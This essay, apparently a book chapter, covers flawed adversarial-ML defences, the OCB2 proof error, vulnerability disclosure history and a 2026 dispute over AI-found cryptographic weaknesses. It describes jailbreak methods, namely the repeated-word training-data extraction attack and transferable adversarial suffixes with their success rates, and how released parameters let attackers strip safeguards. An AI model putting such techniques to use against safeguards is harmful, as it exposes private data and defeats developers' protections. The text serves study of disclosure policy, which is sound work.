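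Carlini's third objection was that DeepSec rated a defence by its average over all the attacks. A defence that stops nine attacks completely and always fails against the tenth would average 90%, but its real robustness is zero because an attacker would use the tenth. Averages are normal in machine learning, but one might have expected security reviewers to object to this one. Carlini posted the critique as a preprint, as critics of machine learning papers do.

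There is little reason to believe that security conferences are better at spotting a broken defence before they publish it. Their advantages mostly come after publication, when critics can get the code and publish an attack if it is interesting enough.

### Why flawed defences get accepted

Carlini gave three explanations in 2020, none of them specific to machine learning conferences. One is that defences are hard to test properly, especially for people who have never had to think like an attacker. Some of the papers proposing the thirteen defences wrongly argued, at length, that their defences did more than hide the gradient.

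He also blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers. Before he wrote, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received 50 to 100 defences per conference. If, for illustration, 30% of reviewers can evaluate a defence and each paper gets three reviewers at random, the chance that none of them is qualified is 0.7³, or 34%. About 26 of 75 defences would then have no qualified reviewer, and some of these would be accepted by luck. An author can also submit a rejected paper to the next conference and get three new reviewers.

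The third explanation is incentives. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept a paper about an idea that didn't work. A good test takes a lot of time, nobody requires it, and the best it can produce is a negative result. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately running bad tests. The new "Negative Results" label at NeurIPS could help if reviewers accept such papers.

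Carlini's advice on scope may be the easiest to follow, because even a reviewer who can't judge an attack can stop penalising authors for a narrow and honest threat model. He said that reviewers wanted a defence to work under every threat model with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that claimed less. This favours exaggerated claims, since in his view almost any paper that claims strong results against all attackers is wrong.

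The same incentives explain why a few people do so much of the correcting. In *Why I attack*, Carlini says he does this work because he likes solving puzzles. A field can't count on many people having that motive, and cryptography doesn't have to, because it rewards successful attacks with publications.

### A proof that stood for fourteen years

Peer review in cryptography also misses errors. At Asiacrypt in 2004, Rogaway presented OCB2, a way of using a block cipher to both encrypt a message and protect it against tampering. He included a proof that OCB2 was secure as long as the cipher was. An international standard included it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could forge a message after seeing just one encryption.

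The forgery is simple. With a cipher that has 128-bit blocks, the attacker gets the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is the number 128 in binary. The attacker XORs the first encrypted block with that number to get the only block of the forged message, then XORs the second block of the original message with its encrypted version to get a valid tag. The recipient always accepts the result. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had extended the attack to reveal the contents of encrypted messages as well.

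The mistake was in how the proof fitted the scheme. OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask before encrypting it. For most blocks it applies the same mask again to the output, but not for the last. Rogaway's theorem allowed a scheme to use both methods, provided that it never used the same mask in both ways. In OCB2, the last block of a short message has the same mask as a middle block of a longer one, so the condition fails as soon as the attacker sends the recipient a message of a different length. This was an outright error of the kind Koblitz and Menezes had collected. The original OCB and its successor OCB3 don't have this flaw.

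The flaw in Rogaway's security proof for OCB2 went unnoticed for fourteen years. The reviewers at Asiacrypt and the experts behind the standard both missed it, and Rogaway is one of the most careful authors in the field. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences before the conference took place. A proof can discourage people from looking for attacks, and this one probably did.

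Once someone found the attack on OCB2, nobody could dispute it, because the security definition specified what counts as a forgery and anyone could check the attack with two XORs. The definition also ruled out a dispute like the one over InstaHide, whose designers said they had never meant their method to be that secure. Crypto gave the combined attack paper a best paper award in 2019, and the next edition of the standard left OCB2 out.

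Language models may soon catch more errors like this one before publication. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck et al., 2026) describes a tool that gives authors private feedback before they submit. In a survey of authors who tried it at ICML 2026, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors the tool had helped may have been more likely to respond, but the figure also suggests how many gaps human reviewers would otherwise have had to find. In July 2026, TMLR began giving every submission one AI review that covers only whether the work is sound.

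### SaTML, a conference for both fields

In 2023 the IEEE, an engineering association, held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Nicolas Papernot, who wrote the comparison with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, was among its founders. Like security conferences, SaTML accepts position papers and systematisations of knowledge as well as new research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* appeared there in the first year. It would have fit poorly at ICML because it proposes no new method and criticises the threat models in other papers.

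SaTML is a sensible answer to the shortage of qualified reviewers, because nearly everyone on its committee works on attacks or defences. But it can't do much about the shortage elsewhere. It publishes a few dozen papers a year, while NeurIPS alone published 7,896 in 2026, and a paper at a large conference still helps a young researcher's career more. If SaTML rejects a paper on a defence, its author can submit it to NeurIPS a few months later, where the reviewers may never have broken a defence.

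## Disclosing flaws and publishing how systems work

Someone who finds a flaw in a working product has to decide whom to tell. If they tell everyone at once, criminals can use the flaw before the manufacturer fixes it. But a manufacturer told privately may do nothing, and its customers won't know that they are at risk. Security researchers argued about this choice throughout the 1990s and 2000s. Most now tell the manufacturer first and publish after a delay.

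### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. The US government responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, to collect reports of security flaws. In its early years CERT/CC passed the reports to manufacturers and normally published nothing until a fix was ready, however long that took. Many manufacturers were slow to fix the flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes a 2004 complaint that software companies used to deny their flaws and that uninformed customers bought the products anyway.

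Frustrated researchers turned to mailing lists, above all Bugtraq, which started in 1993. There they practised full disclosure, publishing everything about a flaw immediately, often with a program that exploits it. This made it impossible for companies to deny the flaw, but it also let anyone on the list exploit it. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for that year's worms. Code Red, one of the worms he cited, is a weak example because Microsoft had released the fix about a month before it spread. A longer wait before publication would not have helped administrators who hadn't installed the fix.

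Most researchers eventually accepted coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the manufacturer time to fix it, and then publishes. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) explains that the private report lets the manufacturer act before attackers learn of the flaw, while publication informs everyone else the flaw affects. People still disagree about how long the finder should wait before publishing. The table gives three well-known policies as they stood in 2025. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, and the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them.

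| Organisation | Normal delay | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, even without a fix | Shorter or longer in unusual cases |
| Project Zero | 90 days for the fix, then 30 more before the details if the fix came in time | 7 days for the fix if attackers already use the flaw |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | Earlier if the manufacturer doesn't respond |

Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install the fix. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw.

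Many companies also pay for reports of flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered one in 1995. A bounty gives the finder a reason not to sell the flaw to criminals, but *Pitfalls* notes that some bounty programmes forbid the access researchers need, and that not all of them protect participants.

### A flaw in the internet's address book

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates names such as bank.example into the numerical addresses that computers use. A user's computer normally sends its request to a nearby server, which gets the address from the machine responsible for bank.example and stores it for a while. The server attaches a random number with 65,536 possible values to each request it sends, so that it can match the reply to the request. An attacker who sends a forged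 reply with the right number before the real reply arrives can direct all the server's users to a fake bank.

Experts had known about this risk for years but considered it small, because an attacker who lost the race had to wait until the server's stored copy of the real answer expired, which could take a day. Kaminsky's attacker avoids the wait by asking the server for names that don't exist, such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example, each of which starts a new race. His forged answers list his own machine as responsible for all of bank.example. If he can send 100 forged answers per race, he wins about one race in 655 and has an even chance of success after about 450 races, which take very little time.

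Most of the major DNS products had the flaw, so Kaminsky couldn't report it to just one company. He told a few people he trusted, and on March 31 sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. The server would send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels, and accept an answer only on the same port. The attacker would then need about 64,000 times as many races, or 29 million in the example. On July 8 the manufacturers released their updates together, because an early update could have given away the flaw in everyone else's products.

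Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public before his talk on August 6. One of them guessed how the attack worked on July 21, and a security firm that knew the details confirmed the guess when it accidentally posted its own explanation. Attack programs appeared within days. Administrators had 13 days to install the update before the details came out, instead of the 29 Kaminsky had planned.

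This was still a fairly successful disclosure, because the fix came first. But the fix only made the attack harder. In August a Russian physicist successfully attacked an updated server in about ten hours over a very fast local connection. Digitally signing DNS answers is a more complete remedy, but it requires changes throughout the internet, and many sites still don't use it.

### Does hiding a design help?

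Companies must also decide whether to publish how a system works before anyone has found a flaw in it. Security researchers since Kerckhoffs have commonly held that openness usually makes systems safer. *Pitfalls* defends this view and asks what AI developers can learn from it.

The paper begins by conceding that if a company builds in the best available protection and also keeps the design secret, the system may well be harder to attack, because attackers first have to find out how it works. But it objects to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, so a company that hides the flaw is betting that nobody else will find it. Secrecy also keeps away outsiders who might have reported the flaw, and it prevents other designers from learning from the mistake.

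*Pitfalls* cites Schneier's warning that publishing source code improves security only when people study the code and developers fix the flaws those people find. Published proofs need checking too. The proof for the encryption scheme OCB2 was public for fourteen years before anyone noticed that it was wrong.

The paper also recommends that designers publish what a system does not protect against. Anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to read a short threat model and see whether the designers meant to cover it. According to the paper, AI researchers have worked more on stating what their systems guarantee than on stating the limits of those guarantees.

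*Pitfalls* argues, against a common objection, that ordinary users can benefit from a published design without understanding it. Patients benefit from drug trials they never read, and people who bank online benefit from encryption that experts have examined. Many people also can't avoid the systems in question, for example when a government uses an algorithm to decide who gets welfare payments. Companies have little incentive to be open because customers rarely demand it, and the paper suggests that regulation could help.

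It is less clear what an AI company would have to publish. A programmer who reads source code can often find the faulty line, but people mostly have to judge a neural network by its inputs and outputs. *Pitfalls* finds little agreement on whether researchers need the parameters, the training data or something else, and notes that "open source AI" has no settled meaning. Publishing a model's parameters also helps attackers more than publishing a cipher's design. Attackers can use the parameters to calculate gradients and train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The concession about secrecy therefore matters more for models than for ciphers, though it is a better argument for withholding parameters than for withholding a description of the training data or the safety tests.

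The evidence for openness is also weaker than the strong consensus suggests. The paper acknowledges that much of it is folklore and institutional memory, with few written records.

### A game between honest and criminal hackers

In October 2026 Park and Park tried to strengthen the case for the consensus with game theory. (Sunoo Park co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support.) In their model, each hacker chooses one system to examine, or none. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Examining an open system has no downsides for the hacker, but the downsides of examining a closed one can include the work of understanding an undocumented design and the risk of a lawsuit.

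A hacker's chance of being the first to find the flaw in a system is w(s) divided by the total of w(s) for everyone examining the system, where s is a hacker's skill and w is a function that increases with skill. If only two hackers are examining the system and they are equally skilled, each has a 50% chance. Well-meaning and malicious hackers are equally skilled on average, but malicious ones usually gain more from a flaw.

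Suppose one good hacker and one bad hacker are equally skilled. A flaw is worth 8 to the good hacker and 100 to the bad one, and examining the closed system costs 10. The good hacker would lose 2 even if he found the closed system's flaw, so he examines the open system. The bad hacker expects 50 if he competes for the open system's flaw and 90 if he has the closed system to himself, so he chooses the closed one. The good hacker then finds and reports the open system's flaw, and the bad hacker exploits the closed system's.

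Secrecy can work in this example if the closed system is costly enough to examine. At a cost of 95, the bad hacker would gain only 5 there, so he goes to the open system and nobody attacks the closed one. This protection disappears once more than 20 equally skilled hackers are examining the open system. Each bad hacker there then expects less than 5 and would do better to move to the closed system, while good hackers still have no reason to move.

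Park and Park prove that this pattern holds much more generally if there are enough hackers. In every equilibrium, where no hacker could gain by changing only his own choice, a good hacker is more likely to be first to find the flaw in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be. The number of hackers needn't be very large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that none do is at most 0.7%.

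The theorem requires that at least a few good hackers can examine open systems without effort, for instance because they find flaws by accident. If everyone has to put in even a little effort, the proof doesn't directly apply, though Park and Park expect the conclusion to hold in practice. They know of no rigorous study that tests the idea on real systems, and one would be hard to do because nobody can observe how often attackers would have broken a closed system if it had been open.

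The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a flaw stops being dangerous once a good hacker finds it. That assumption is reasonable for software the manufacturer can fix, but less so for a language model.

### When the flaw is in a model

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. OpenAI could block requests of this kind, but the researchers warned that blocking an exploit does not fix the underlying vulnerability. The model had still memorised the passages, and another prompt might extract them.

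Disclosure deadlines make less sense for a weakness in a machine learning model than for a software flaw. When Project Zero publishes a software flaw after 90 days, there is usually an update that removes it. A company told about a weakness in its model may have blocked only the reported prompts, so publishing after 90 days may be almost as risky as publishing after one. But keeping a particular jailbreak secret probably protects little, since attackers who adapt to a defence usually find another one. Delay is easier to justify when researchers have found a general method that others are unlikely to discover soon.

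One attack may also work on several companies' models. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published a program that used models anyone could download to compose strings of apparent gibberish. Adding these strings to harmful requests also got past the safeguards of commercial models. The success rate reached 84% for OpenAI's models but was only 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude. The companies could block the published strings, but the program could produce more. Kaminsky faced a similar coordination problem with DNS, but the manufacturers could agree on a common fix. Zou and colleagues had to warn several competitors, none of which had a complete remedy, and nobody could update the copies of models that people had already downloaded.

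Reports about models are also hard to check. Two people who run the same version of a program usually see the same flaw, but a language model may give a forbidden answer in only three of a hundred attempts. If the company changes the model without announcing it, the finder can't show that the flaw ever existed, and outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or only blocked one prompt. A useful report therefore has to record the exact version, date and settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

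### Permission to test

In August 2008, a few days after Kaminsky's talk, Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students, and a federal judge stopped them from presenting weaknesses in the city's transit tickets at another conference in Las Vegas. The order did little to keep the weaknesses secret, because the organisers had already handed out the slides and the authority's court filing contained the students' confidential report. A judge lifted the order ten days later.

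Such cases discourage other researchers. Park and Park draw on interviews with white-hat hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed. Many feel a duty to report what they find, even at considerable personal risk. Money matters too, and one said that he would probably report a flaw today, but that 10 or 15 years ago he would have "taken every dollar" he could get. The interviews also suggest that companies still fairly often deny flaws and leave them unfixed.

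The law in the United States has become somewhat more favorable to security researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. *Pitfalls* reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study their weaknesses, and that some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings. Closing a researcher's account ends the research if the model is available only from the company. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' terms and not from copyright law.

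In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for the same work. Someone who wants bomb instructions could falsely claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent institutions could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after closing an account. That would deal with most impostors, but it would also favour people with university positions over hobbyists, who have found many of the best-known jailbreaks.

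A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and disclosure programmes that cover more than traditional security bugs. It also proposed a coordination centre that would pass a report to every company whose model might have the flaw, so that researchers would no longer have to find a contact at each developer. CERT/CC does roughly this for software.

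AI companies have adopted parts of coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty excluded jailbreaks, but in August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to dangerous biology questions. The companies choose who takes part in these programmes, and OpenAI required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programmes therefore include the private report that begins coordinated disclosure, but not the publication that is supposed to follow.

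In terms of Park and Park's model, a safe harbour is probably a better investment than a bounty. A bounty has to compete with what criminals would pay, whereas a safe harbour removes the fear of a lawsuit or a closed account, which mainly deters honest researchers. Criminals already expect to break the rules and can open another account under a false name.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

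On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The official notices left it unclear how worried people should be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the joint notice found no immediate and widespread threat.

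Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

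By then newspapers were reporting that the NSA had asked the companies to stop this kind of research. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the agency's request. Anthropic had reportedly been holding back since October and Google since November. The sources also say that the NSA is considering further rules, which might require people in the AI industry to have a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency a first look at any significant finding.

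The NSA denies part of this. In a statement to Lotz (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026), the agency said it "is not slowing down advances in technology" and is helping the companies protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

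The case for a pause is fairly strong in the short term. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Further research might therefore produce a working attack, and some intelligence officials fear that China would steal it. The companies are responsible for their own security. Manufacturers cannot repair a mathematical weakness with an update, so everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years on this replacement but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when.

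Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to define secure encryption in 1982, accepts the need for caution about publishing but not for slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to protect their systems. But she argues that confidence in cryptography comes from surviving scrutiny, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. An adversary can keep working while American researchers wait. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a blunter version of this objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

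The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument with approval, yet the companies are also restricting what other people can do with their models. On December 8 the cryptographer Paul Grubbs described Anthropic's new rules in an essay, *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026). The rules forbid customers to use Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, including the post-quantum standards, and apply even to members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic admits that its safeguards may block some legitimate work, such as designing new cryptography, but expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models.

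That figure is little help in judging how much the safeguards hinder research. It means fewer than 6 sessions in 100,000, but cryptographers are a tiny share of Claude's users, so the safeguards could block most of their work on attacks and still stay below that rate. The rules also make it harder for outsiders to test the post-quantum standards just as everyone is being urged to adopt them. The attack on HAWK showed how much a capable model can find in a scheme that experts had examined for two years.

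Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but expects broad restrictions to do a lot of harm. Engineers would lose the models' help in finding vulnerable systems and designing replacements. Large companies could probably negotiate exceptions, but start-ups and independent researchers could not. Over time, good cryptographers might leave American universities for other countries or for secret work at AI companies. He also suspects the NSA would get the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at times over the past half-century. Reuters describes a clearance requirement as potentially the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and ultimately failed to control encryption software.

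The NSA told everyone to replace the affected cryptography, which made the weakness less useful for its own spying. This is at least partial evidence against suspicion of the agency. The suspicion is still understandable, because an agency that sees every weakness first could use some of them before anyone else knows.

The value of restrictions depends on how soon someone else could make the same discoveries. Two companies had already made theirs separately, which suggests that others may soon do the same. A pause of a few months could still be worthwhile if organisations use the time to replace vulnerable systems, but permanent restrictions would hold back the people who obey them long after foreign models had caught up. According to Grubbs, the secrecy about which cryptography was at risk ended five days after the first warning, when The New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography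 as an area of concern on December 7.

Kaminsky also withheld the details of his attack, but he set a date for publishing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have not, and a date is harder to choose in their case. Someone who records encrypted messages today could read them years later if the methods became public, even if everyone had moved to new cryptography by then. A long delay may therefore be justified, but the public shouldn't have to rely on the companies and the NSA alone to judge how serious the weaknesses are. A panel of independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish its view of the danger, much as one did for the lattice papers. It could also review at fixed intervals whether the methods still need to be secret.
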